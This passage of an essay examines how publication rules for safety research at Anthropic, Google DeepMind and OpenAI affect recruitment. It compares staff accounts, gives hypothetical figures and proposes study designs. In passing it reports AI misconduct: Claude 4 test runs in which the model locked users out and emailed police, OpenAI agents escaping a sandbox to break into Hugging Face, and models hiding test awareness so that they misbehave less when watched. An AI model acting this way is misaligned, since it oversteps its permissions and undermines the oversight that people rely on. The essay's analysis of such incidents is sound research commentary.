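Few others seem to have left for the same reason. Hundreds of Google employees signed a letter opposing classified work, but Turner knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, a director who worked on security for Android phones. When Dean left in August, Turner noted that no public information connected the departure to the deal.

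An open publication policy doesn't protect a company from losing researchers. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026), Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly.

The DeepMind evidence that comes closest to supporting the publication theory is about the work people expected to do. A former engineer told Nolan that those who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". For them, the right to publish may matter little without time to do publishable research. A company that relaxed its review process but kept everyone busy with products would probably not win them back.

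### How many hires publication adds

In a hypothetical example, a company hires 20 safety researchers, and 12 say its publication policy mattered to them. When the company asks those 12 whether they would have refused the job without the policy, three say yes, and nine say they would have come anyway for the work, the pay or the colleagues.

The company has gained 3 counterfactual hires, meaning people who would not have joined without the publication policy. They make up only 15% of the new staff, although a recruiter could truthfully say that publication mattered to 60%. Amodei's remark that interpretability is "often a draw" is the kind of evidence that leads to the 60% figure.

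Even a gain of three researchers may be too high an estimate, because the company would otherwise have offered those jobs to other people. If the next-best candidates were 80% as good, the gain would be 3 × 0.2, or 0.6 of a researcher. The benefit to AI safety as a whole might be smaller still if all three would otherwise have done similar work for a rival.

The figure of 3 may also be too low. The survey question was whether people would have refused an offer, so the count omits anyone who would never have applied without reading the team's papers. If that was true of 2 of the other 17, publishing brought in 5 people, although the promise of being able to publish in future still accounts for only 3. The survey also excludes existing staff who would leave under stricter rules. DeepMind lost an experienced researcher when Carlini left, and a survey of its new hires would not have recorded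 that.

### A study that could measure it

Economists have studied a similar question in other sciences. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists had received and found that employers who let scientists publish tended to offer lower pay. Comparing offers to the same person mattered because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which could hide the trade-off in a comparison between different people.

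The same method would work less well for AI safety, because only a few companies train frontier models. Candidates who accepted less money to join Anthropic might do so for the freedom to publish, the mission, the colleagues or the chance of valuable shares. Every Anthropic offer would include all of these, so their effects would be hard to separate.

Researchers could separate the appeal of publication from that of pay, computing power and a company's safety record by asking candidates to choose between hypothetical jobs. Each candidate would see about ten pairs of offers in which these four features varied at random. If candidates split evenly between $400,000 with no embargo and $460,000 with a six-month embargo, all else being equal, they would value immediate publication at about $60,000 a year. The sample should include people who turned down jobs at these companies, because a survey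 of current staff would miss those put off by the publication rules.

People may be more idealistic about imaginary jobs than real ones, so the researchers should also record what each candidate did next. If the candidates whose survey answers showed the most concern for publishing went on to accept jobs with strict publication rules, the survey's estimate would be too high.

DeepMind could also use its own records to compare its rates of offer acceptance and resignation before and after it tightened its publication rules. If the tighter rules put researchers off, acceptances should have fallen more among safety researchers than among engineers who never expected to publish. Comparing the two groups would control for anything that affected both equally, such as slow progress on Gemini, but not for the Pentagon deal, which may have troubled safety researchers more.

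The cleanest test would be an experiment in which a company added a written guarantee to half its offers, chosen at random, promising a decision on any safety paper within 30 days. If the guarantee raised the acceptance rate from 60% to 70%, the company would need about 350 offers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Few safety teams are likely to make 700 offers in a year, and new staff might reasonably object if they learned that colleagues had received a guarantee they had not.

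## Whether safety teams may publish more freely than capabilities teams

A guarantee like the one in that experiment would be new. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have made public statements about what they publish, but none seems to have promised its safety researchers a decision by a certain date or a way to appeal a refusal. Carlini got some private assurances before he joined Anthropic.

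Safety researchers at all three companies almost certainly publish more freely than the colleagues who train the models, but this tells an applicant little because the companies now reveal very little about how they train their best models. An applicant would learn more by asking whether a safety team can publish results that hurt its employer, either by helping a competitor or by making the product look bad. The companies seem to differ on this, although most of the evidence comes from a few current and former employees who each saw only part of the process.

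### Anthropic

Anthropic has the clearest written rule of the three companies. In its 2023 statement of its views on safety, it wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research. It divided alignment research into two types. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, such as RLHF. "Alignment science", which includes interpretability, tests how well those methods work and whether a model is really aligned. Anthropic did not promise to publish either type, and said only that it had focused on releasing "a steady stream of safety-oriented research".

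A researcher's freedom under this rule depends on how the company classifies the work. Anthropic counts research that improves reinforcement learning algorithms as capabilities research, but counts RLHF, which uses such an algorithm, as alignment research. A much better way to train models on human feedback could therefore count as either. Anthropic published its early methods freely, including Constitutional AI in December 2022, although it acknowledged that techniques like this are often "economically valuable". In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and rewrites its answers according to a list of written principles.

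The difficulty could affect a lot of safety research. One commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* thought that scalable oversight makes up a large share of safety research at these companies, and that it is useful enough for capabilities that the companies probably wouldn't want to publish it by default. In 2023 Anthropic thought scalable oversight might be the most promising way to train systems that exceed human abilities while remaining safe.

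The rule still seemed to hold in 2026. Anthropic had the statement on its website that July, and Carlini had described the same division between safety and capabilities in March 2025. But companies have dropped firmer commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a panel of reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated promises to pause development if their systems approached specified danger levels. A rule about what a company "generally" does would be easier to abandon, and outsiders might not notice for a long time.

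Anthropic no longer seems to follow one part of its 2023 statement. It said then that it aimed to be careful about demonstrating what the most advanced models can do, even when it published nothing about how it made them. As an example, it said that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and at first kept it for safety research. Anthropic still keeps its training methods private, but it now sells some of the most capable models in the world, and its staff demonstrate the models' abilities in public, as Carlini did in his talk about security flaws.

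Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the company releases all its safety work, but staff have described a more selective practice. In late 2023, a prominent member of the technical staff told the essay's author that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. The author's impression was that Anthropic usually leaned toward publishing but decided case by case, weighing the good a paper would do against the commercial cost and the danger of dual-use results, which help safety but also help someone build stronger models or do harm. A lead researcher gave the author much the same answer in 2025.

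The staff's version is more believable than Amodei's, because hardly any research organization writes up everything it learns. But both employees were anonymous and sound senior, and a new hire might have a harder time publishing a risky draft.

Anthropic has also published findings that embarrassed it. The system card for Claude 4, a report released with the model in May 2025, described tests in which the model had access to a computer's command line and was told to take initiative. When its users appeared to be doing something seriously wrong, it sometimes locked them out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic wrote that this behavior could reach "concerning extremes". A commenter on the essay recalled many news articles vilifying Claude as a result, and thought the company had been punished for its openness. Another reader had thought Anthropic was advertising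 the behavior as a feature.

The press coverage suggests that publishing this had a downside for the company. However, a company's leaders approve its system cards and may see a benefit in looking candid, so the card is weak evidence of whether a researcher could publish an embarrassing result that those leaders would rather keep quiet. Anthropic has not publicly described its approval steps in any detail, and there seems to be no public account of a safety paper that it refused to publish.

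### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published no rule comparable to Anthropic's, so outsiders know its policy mainly from an April 2025 Financial Times article. The reporters, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris, spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They reported the six-month embargo on "strategic" papers and said that researchers now had to convince several staff members before they could publish.

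DeepMind's publication limits were only partly meant to protect trade secrets. Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that might help competitors or show that Gemini was weaker than a rival's model, according to Investing.com's summary of the article, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The Financial Times described one such paper, on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, which DeepMind reportedly blocked because publishing it might look like an attack on a rival.

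That case is odd if the only aim was to beat OpenAI, since the paper would have embarrassed OpenAI and done Google little harm. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company does not block papers about security flaws, and publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaws. It did so in November 2023, when Carlini and other DeepMind researchers, working with several universities, published a method for making ChatGPT reveal its training data, after giving OpenAI 90 days to respond. Both accounts may be true if the company usually allowed such papers but made one exception.

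DeepMind defended the changes in a statement at the time, reported by Nolan, saying that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research outside the company. It did not confirm or deny the six-month figure in the statement, and it has not said what makes a paper "strategic".

None of these reports mentions an exemption for safety research. Most alignment papers probably don't need one, because they contain little that would help a competitor's chatbot. But according to the essay's summary, the reported reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons covered Gemini's safety as well as its capabilities. A paper showing that Gemini is easier to trick into giving dangerous advice than GPT-4 would be safety research, and could be among the hardest for a DeepMind employee to publish. Carlini complained that he got papers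 out only by forcing them through, which also suggests that security research, at least, had no reliable exemption.

DeepMind's safety team has continued to publish a lot. The day after the Financial Times article, the company released a paper of more than 100 pages on its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The team had also recently published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Both publications were useful to other researchers, but neither was especially awkward for Google.

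Google's 2026 reorganization may matter more for research on how its products affect people. Around August, the company announced internally that it would move a 90-person team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, and studied the psychological effects of talking to chatbots. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says that some members worried about their research independence and their access to Gemini's developers. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

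Google denied that the change would affect its safety work, and said that combining its responsibility teams would strengthen their influence on its products. The reports don't describe any change to publication rules. But if a psychologist on the team found that a Gemini product made some users' depression worse, her division's leaders would also be responsible for persuading governments not to regulate that product too strictly. They might still let her publish, but they would have a stronger reason to hesitate than a research director would.

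In August 2026, Hassabis handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer. Kavukcuoglu could loosen the 2025 rules so that fewer researchers leave, or tighten them to protect Gemini, but he does not seem to have announced either.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's written commitment to share alignment research when it was safe comes from Leike and colleagues (2022). Later accounts suggest that publishing became harder, especially for people who worked on policy. In August 2024, after resigning, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Brundage made similar complaints about publishing his own work when he left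 in October 2024.

Two former employees told the essay's author more in 2025. One, a policy researcher, said that approval required more steps than a few years earlier, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. The other, a member of the technical staff, said that the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish while it existed.

In July 2025, Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that OpenAI did not publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, who still worked there, replied that the company did publish most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He said the unpublished work was mostly about more practical dangers, and that he had never met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Steven Adler, who had previously worked on safety at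 OpenAI, said he had met resistance in a few projects.

The two accounts are compatible, and Gao soon moved closer to Adler's. He said people he trusted had told him that OpenAI had probably blocked a number of papers on existential risk, and that he might have been lucky. He also described himself as unusually willing to ignore incentives, and warned that an average employee trying to do the same work might not feel as free.

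OpenAI employees' experiences of publishing may differ partly because they write about different subjects. A technical paper about the internal workings of a small model rarely causes trouble for the company. But a paper arguing that nobody is ready for AGI could end up in a newspaper or a congressional hearing, so the company's lawyers and lobbyists would want to read it first.

OpenAI's economists are a useful comparison because they work on neither safety nor capabilities. Windows Central, summarizing a WIRED report, says that at least two researchers left amid concerns that the company had become too guarded about publishing findings that showed AI in a bad light. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that his team was becoming an advocacy arm of the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism in an internal memo. If Cunningham was right,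 whether OpenAI publishes a finding may depend mainly on how it would affect the company's public image. A safety team could then publish freely unless its findings were alarming.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 three members of OpenAI's safety staff lost their jobs in a dispute about how they had handled information and what they had told outsiders. The dispute was not about a refusal to publish a paper, and neither side has said that it was.

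OpenAI dismissed researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and program manager Jasmine Wang around the start of the month. The company first said an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of a serious accident. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let researchers from two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Korbak was the technical contact at OpenAI for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI.

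All three say OpenAI explained their firings only briefly, and they dispute the reasons it gave. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said the company blamed how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

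In a joint letter on October 8, the three also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had covered the subject in September. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to give outside auditors less access, and wrote that current employees had become afraid to speak up.

OpenAI rejected this account and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also describes an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the three former employees' recommendations on outside testing and monitoring,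 but wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and it may have good reasons to keep them private. People can sincerely care about safety and still break a reasonable confidentiality rule. But if OpenAI has been equally vague with its remaining staff, they can't easily tell what to avoid, and the cautious ones will probably avoid things the rules allow.

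The case is still relevant to how freely safety staff can share research, because a lot of sharing happens before publication. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from his materials before sharing them. In a publication review, sensitive details would also have been removed, but someone else would have decided which ones they were. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend showing risky drafts to a few trusted outsiders, but OpenAI's researchers may now hesitate to do this without written permission, even if the company's rules for papers have not changed.

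### The companies compared

The table gives the latest dated evidence on each point. "None known" means only that no refusal or fixed delay has become widely known.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Capabilities research generally stays private (2023, still online in 2026) | No detailed public rule | Shares alignment research when safe (2022) |
| Approval | Case by case (2023) | Several people must agree (2025) | More steps than before for policy research (2025) |
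| Fixed delay | None known | Six months for "strategic" papers (2025) | None known |
| Refusals | None known | Papers on weaknesses in Gemini and in OpenAI's models (2025) | Secondhand reports of blocked papers (2025) |
| Staff accounts | Very free, though not everything comes out (2025) | Harder than before (2025) | Gao met no resistance, Adler did (2025) |

Anthropic is probably the most open of the three toward safety research, because its written rule and its staff's accounts agree. But journalists have examined DeepMind's publication rules much more closely than Anthropic's, and OpenAI has more former employees who criticize it in public. Critical accounts from a few Anthropic researchers could quickly change this assessment.

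Anthropic explicitly cites the distinction between safety and capabilities as a reason to publish safety research and withhold capabilities research. DeepMind's reported rules depend on how strategic a paper is, so safety papers would be easier to publish mostly because they are less valuable to competitors. If a safety technique became commercially important, an Anthropic researcher who wanted to publish it could appeal to the company's stated principles, while a DeepMind researcher would have to argue that the paper was not strategic.

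Other developers don't necessarily favor safety research in this way. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and published a paper explaining how it used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. Anthropic would class that work as capabilities research and normally keep it private. DeepSeek has been much less prominent in alignment research, so its capabilities researchers may well have more freedom to publish than its safety researchers, or at least more to publish.

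Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 and 2024 report on Llama 3 each covered both training and safety testing. Such reports give safety staff public credit but no special freedom to publish, since the company decides on the whole document at once. There is too little public testimony from safety staff at Meta or Elon Musk's xAI to compare either company with the three above.

### Why counting papers does not settle it

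Outsiders can count published papers much more easily than refusals to publish. The 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected amount to fewer than three a month from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together. Neither that count nor Shah's rough comparison of the three companies' output goes beyond 2024, so both mostly describe the period before DeepMind's reported embargo.

Delaney and colleagues also looked for subjects the companies had neglected. They found no paper specifically about making groups of AI agents safe, although DeepMind had published on how agents interact more generally. Two years later, OpenAI's agents worked as a group to attack Hugging Face. Companies may have been hiding research on this danger, but the gap could just as well mean that hardly anyone there was working on it.

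The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, graded AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic ranked first overall and in five of the six subject areas, partly because of its technical research. Its overall grade was a C+, while OpenAI and DeepMind each received a C. The grades cover a company's whole approach to safety, including governance and risk assessment, so a company with strict publication review could still get a high one.

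*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests a study of how often each company publishes safety papers and other papers over time, which would be worth doing. If capabilities papers fell by 80% after a company tightened its publication rules and safety papers fell by only 10%, safety teams would probably have kept more of their freedom. But the company might also have moved its capabilities researchers to product work, and they would then have written fewer papers even if none were blocked from publishing.

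An invented example shows how misleading the number of papers can be. Two companies, A and B, each employ 50 safety researchers, who submit drafts for approval over a year.

| Company | Drafts submitted | Papers approved | Papers per researcher | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 0.4 | 50% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 100% |

Company A publishes twice as many papers per researcher as Company B and looks more open, but it refuses half of what its researchers submit. Company B refuses nothing, and its researchers may write less because most of them are building safeguards for products. A candidate who wants time to write papers might reasonably choose A, while one with a particular controversial paper in mind should prefer B.

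Neither company's safety figures show whether its safety team has more freedom than its capabilities team. Suppose A's capabilities researchers also submit 40 drafts but get only 2 approved, while B approves all 10 of its capabilities drafts. A safety draft at A is then ten times as likely to be approved as a capabilities draft, while B approves both at the same rate. A's safety researchers can therefore publish much more freely than A's capabilities researchers, but less freely than B's safety researchers.

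Approval rates can also mislead. If A's safety researchers learn which kinds of papers the company refuses, they may stop writing them. The next year they submit 20 drafts and the company approves them all. A's approval rate has risen from 50% to 100%, but it publishes the same number of papers as before and its researchers are no freer to publish. To detect this, someone would have to ask the researchers which papers they had decided not to write.

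## What stays unpublished, and whether recruitment shapes the choice

Calvin French-Owen worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*. In a blog post the month after he left, he wrote that more people there worked on safety than a reader of LessWrong might guess. He mostly saw them work on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection, in which text in a web page or document gives a model instructions that didn't come from its user. He saw less work on models that might seek power or rapidly improve themselves. He added that most of the safety work "isn't published" and that OpenAI should do more to get it out.

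This is one engineer's impression, and he gave no figures, but it fits Leo Gao's reply that the unpublished work mostly concerned practical dangers. If both are right, most of what OpenAI keeps private is routine work to protect a widely used product, and only a small part is about losing control of AI.

*On closed-door AI safety research* quotes the remark and lists possible explanations. Its author is confident that companies keep some safety research private but much less sure why, and suspects that ordinary reasons explain most of the secrecy.

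### Ordinary reasons

The simplest explanation for why some work stays unpublished is that writing takes time, and OpenAI's alignment blog is good evidence for it. When the blog opened in December 2025, OpenAI said it would carry work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". *Announcing OpenAI's alignment research blog* expressed hope that the new blog would be a "lower-friction home" than the company's main blog. Some of this research came out once it was easier to publish, so the effort of producing a full paper had probably helped hold it back. But the blog started with only two technical posts, and outsiders can't tell how much similar work is still private.

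Companies may also reward other work more than publishing. Gao said that OpenAI values doing things in the real world above academic publishing, and rewards its staff accordingly. He guessed that this was why so little of the practical safety work was published. He also expected fewer promotions and less respect for doing the alignment research he thought mattered most. His account suggests that a company can discourage papers without refusing any, because ambitious employees will notice which colleagues get promoted.

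A third possibility is that much safety engineering seems too minor to write up. Suppose a team makes a filter for dangerous requests more accurate by correcting some labels, adjusting a threshold and retraining it on last month's attacks. A conference would probably reject a paper on any one of these steps, although together they might protect more people than a new method would. The essay offers no direct evidence for this, but small findings also go unpublished as papers in interpretability, a more glamorous field. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023) includes minor points that the interpretability team was "unlikely to ever write a paper about".

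Unpublished results don't always stay secret. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the essay's author that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". A researcher at another San Francisco company may hear about a useful trick from a friend, but a researcher in Beijing probably won't.

### Interested reasons

Safety hoarding means keeping useful safety research private for commercial gain. A company might want customers to think it is the only safe choice, or hope to be the first to comply when laws become stricter. It might also hide a technique that works but costs too much to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company wasn't using it.

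Nobody seems to have documented a clear case at an AI company. The essay's best evidence comes from a study of self-driving cars by Sandhaus and colleagues, whose interviewees saw safety knowledge as their companies' private advantage. One called data "the new gold". The comparison has limits, because car buyers care a great deal about whether their own car will crash.

A commenter on the essay, writing as a business customer, objected that they would not care how much an AI supplier added to the risk of human extinction, since everyone bears that risk whichever supplier they use. A company would therefore gain little by keeping secret a method that only prevented catastrophes. The essay's author replied that preventing catastrophes overlaps with the kind of safety customers care about. A model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks costs the customer money and is also a warning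 sign of something much worse.

If the commenter is right, the techniques that companies withhold should mostly be ones that also improve their products. Gao said OpenAI explicitly encourages safety work that is useful for capabilities, and that colleagues are generally confused when he sees this as a drawback, so OpenAI may have many such techniques. But these may also be the techniques with the best public-spirited reasons for secrecy, so outsiders can't infer a company's motive from its decision to withhold one.

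The evidence for fear of bad press is stronger, since former staff at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described it. Anthropic is a partial counterexample. Its models' behavior brought it hostile headlines in 2025, but Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude and an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents. The incidents affected people outside the company, so they might have become public anyway. The October report is better evidence of openness because it includes actions Anthropic observed during its internal use of Claude, which outsiders would have had trouble discovering.

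Companies may be especially reluctant to publish a problem they can't solve, as one former policy researcher said of OpenAI. If a company discloses a problem without a fix, people ask why it is still selling the product. Waiting is reasonable if the company expects to have a fix in a few weeks. But if nobody knows how to fix the problem, the company could wait for years, and the outsiders most likely to find a solution wouldn't know one was needed.

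Ordinary reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work, because there is a lot of routine work and little time to write it up. Self-interested reasons may affect far fewer papers, but those papers are more likely to matter to other companies or the public.

### Whether recruiting favors striking results

A company that publishes partly to attract staff has some reason to favor results that are new, surprising and easy to illustrate. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature is a good example, because people can enjoy it without understanding the mathematics. A paper that confirms somebody else's result, or describes a year of maintenance on a filter, would probably attract fewer applicants.

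No manager seems to have said publicly that a company published a paper because it would help with hiring, or withheld one because it wouldn't. The best available test is whether companies publish unflattering or dull results at all, and they have published several on sparse autoencoders.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether the concept-like signals that a sparse autoencoder picks out inside a model help detect harmful user requests. They compared these signals with a linear probe, a much simpler detector that learns a weighted sum of the model's internal activity from labeled examples.

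The researchers trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts, using one of Google's open Gemma models. Some included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They had expected the autoencoder to do well on this test, because a detector based on a few real concepts should be less easily misled by incidental wording.

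The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one signal from the autoencoder could not learn the training examples. With about 20 signals it learned them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoder did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant details, such as ending in brackets, which a detector could have used to tell them apart without detecting harm. The team corrected these differences before the comparison and acknowledged that this may have helped the linear probe win.

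Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders. The criticism applied to their own team's work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies publish only successes. However, they shared the results as informal notes that they didn't consider "a good fit for turning into a paper". A negative result about a famous method is also striking, and far fewer people would have read about the failure of an obscure one.

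The shortage of negative results doesn't seem to come only from companies. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also tested the method on detection tasks. Even where it first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data, they got similar results with simpler tools. They remarked that there were "surprisingly few negative results" about how well it worked in practice.

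Their informal account of the project, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, helps explain why. They were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared when they found a stronger method for comparison. This discouraged them because they had wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform the other methods. A less patient group might have published the promising results as a success. Hope and a weak comparison would have been enough to produce that paper, even if nobody involved was recruiting.

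Negative results can also be good for recruitment. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team admitted in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had made "significant tactical errors" in its work on autoencoders. It had judged progress by how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activity with only a few signals, and in the first six months had learned little about whether they would be useful. It now wanted to test methods on concrete tasks as early as possible, and asked other researchers to do the same. Researchers tired of overpromising might find this more attractive than another report of success.

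Two of the people who reported negative results also did well afterwards. Joshua Engels co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Subhash Kantamneni was joint first author of a major Anthropic paper in 2026. Evidently neither company minded hiring or working with people who had criticized a popular method, and their care may have counted in their favor.

Labs also publish some duller work. An earlier progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team included replications, small investigations and negative results that did not meet the team's standard for a paper. OpenAI's blog is a similar outlet, and the hiring notice in its first post suggests that the company thought readers of informal work might make good recruits. Specialists often care more about a team's honesty and thoroughness than about how exciting its results are.

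These examples show that failed attempts and replications can reach the public, but they all come from alignment and interpretability research, so they provide little evidence about the routine safeguards in French-Owen's list. Companies may publish less about those safeguards partly because of recruiting, but attackers' interest in the details and the pressure to ship products would be enough to explain it.

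### Interpretability with a shorter deadline

Anthropic's interpretability team has produced some of the most striking safety research, so its shift toward safety work that will be useful within 18 months may affect what it publishes. Lindsey says the team made this change partly because models' written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on, and cites Anthropic's own results and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. The team is also continuing some basic research into how models think and apply their training to new situations.

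Lindsey does not say that the team will publish less, so any effect on publication is an inference. A May 2026 paper suggests that the new work can still be public. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from that description. They rewarded the pair when the reconstruction was close to the original, which encouraged the first copy to put useful information into its description.

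Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. The tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods. Anthropic released the training code and versions of the tool for popular open models. This applied safety work on a commercial product produced a paper as easy to illustrate as the earlier basic research.

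Accident investigations will probably also produce public reports, since Lindsey considers clear public communication part of the work. But lawyers are likely to review those reports more carefully than a paper about how a model does arithmetic, especially if a model has attacked someone else's computers. Researchers may have less control over the timing and wording, and may get less individual credit if the company presents the report as its own.

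Keeping a monitor running will probably be the hardest work to publish. A researcher might spend a year halving its false alarms and then find the details too sensitive to release. If the shorter deadline leads more of the team to do this work, the team will probably publish less per person, even if the company's rules stay the same.

Some recruits may still prefer it. DeepMind's December 2025 post praises an example from Lindsey's own team. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing tests, but researchers realized that the model had become better at recognizing tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity that was associated with this awareness, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%.

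The researchers found the direction by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, and it worked better than sparse autoencoders, which had years of work behind them. This might thrill someone who wants to affect whether a model is safe to release, but its simplicity might disappoint someone hoping to invent a beautiful theory of neural networks. Anthropic may therefore attract more people who want quick practical results and fewer who want to reverse engineer an entire model. People in the second group also have fewer places to go, because DeepMind's team had already turned away from full reverse engineering, though it still thinks the work is worth somebody's time. Universities and smaller research groups might benefit by recruiting them.

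Many candidates will be slow to notice the change. A student who chooses a career after reading a 2024 paper could apply in 2027 for a job that no longer involves much research of that kind.

### What a candidate can learn before accepting

A team's papers show what it works on, how carefully it tests its claims, and whether junior researchers get to be first authors. They can also give a rough idea of publication delays. If a paper describes an experiment run on a model shortly before the model's release, the time between that release and the paper's publication can't be much shorter than the time it took to finish, write and approve the work.

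Papers are a poor guide to how a team spends its time. Suppose a team completes 20 projects in a year, of which 5 give striking results and 15 are routine or unsuccessful. It publishes 4 of the striking ones and 3 of the others. Striking results make up 57% of its papers but only 25% of its projects, so a new employee who expected the job to resemble the papers would be disappointed. The gap would be the same whether the team chose its papers to impress recruits or just didn't have time to write up the rest.

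The candidate would have to ask about the missing projects, and about how the company treats the people who worked on them. Some useful questions are:

- How many drafts did the team submit for approval last year, how many came out, and how long did the slowest one take?
- When did the company last refuse a safety paper or insist on major changes, and who decided?
- Which projects ended without a draft, and why?
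- How much do papers count toward promotion compared with work on products?
- If I leave during a review, can my co-authors still publish the paper with my name on it?
- What may I say about my unpublished work after I leave?

Asking about the slowest paper is useful because an average approval time can hide a long delay. If a company approves nine papers in 10 days each and a tenth in 210 days, the average is only 30 days. The tenth paper may well be the controversial one, and a candidate who wants to write papers like it should expect to wait much longer than a month.

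An interviewer may not be free to describe a refused paper, so a vague answer about its subject isn't necessarily a bad sign. The interviewer can more easily say how many papers were refused and who decided. If the interviewer says the company has never refused anything, the question about unfinished projects matters more, because a perfect approval rate can hide self-censorship.

People starting a job are most likely to forget the questions about leaving it. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised in their exit agreements not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped this practice after it became public. Before accepting an offer, a candidate should ask to read the confidentiality terms and check whether they cover general methods as well as trade secrets. This is especially important for someone who will work on production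 monitors, because they may have no papers to show their next employer.

A recent hire without an established reputation, or someone who has left the team, would be a better person to ask than someone as unusual as Carlini or Gao. If a manager makes a promise that matters to the decision, the candidate should try to get it in writing, since the manager may have changed jobs by the time the first paper is ready.
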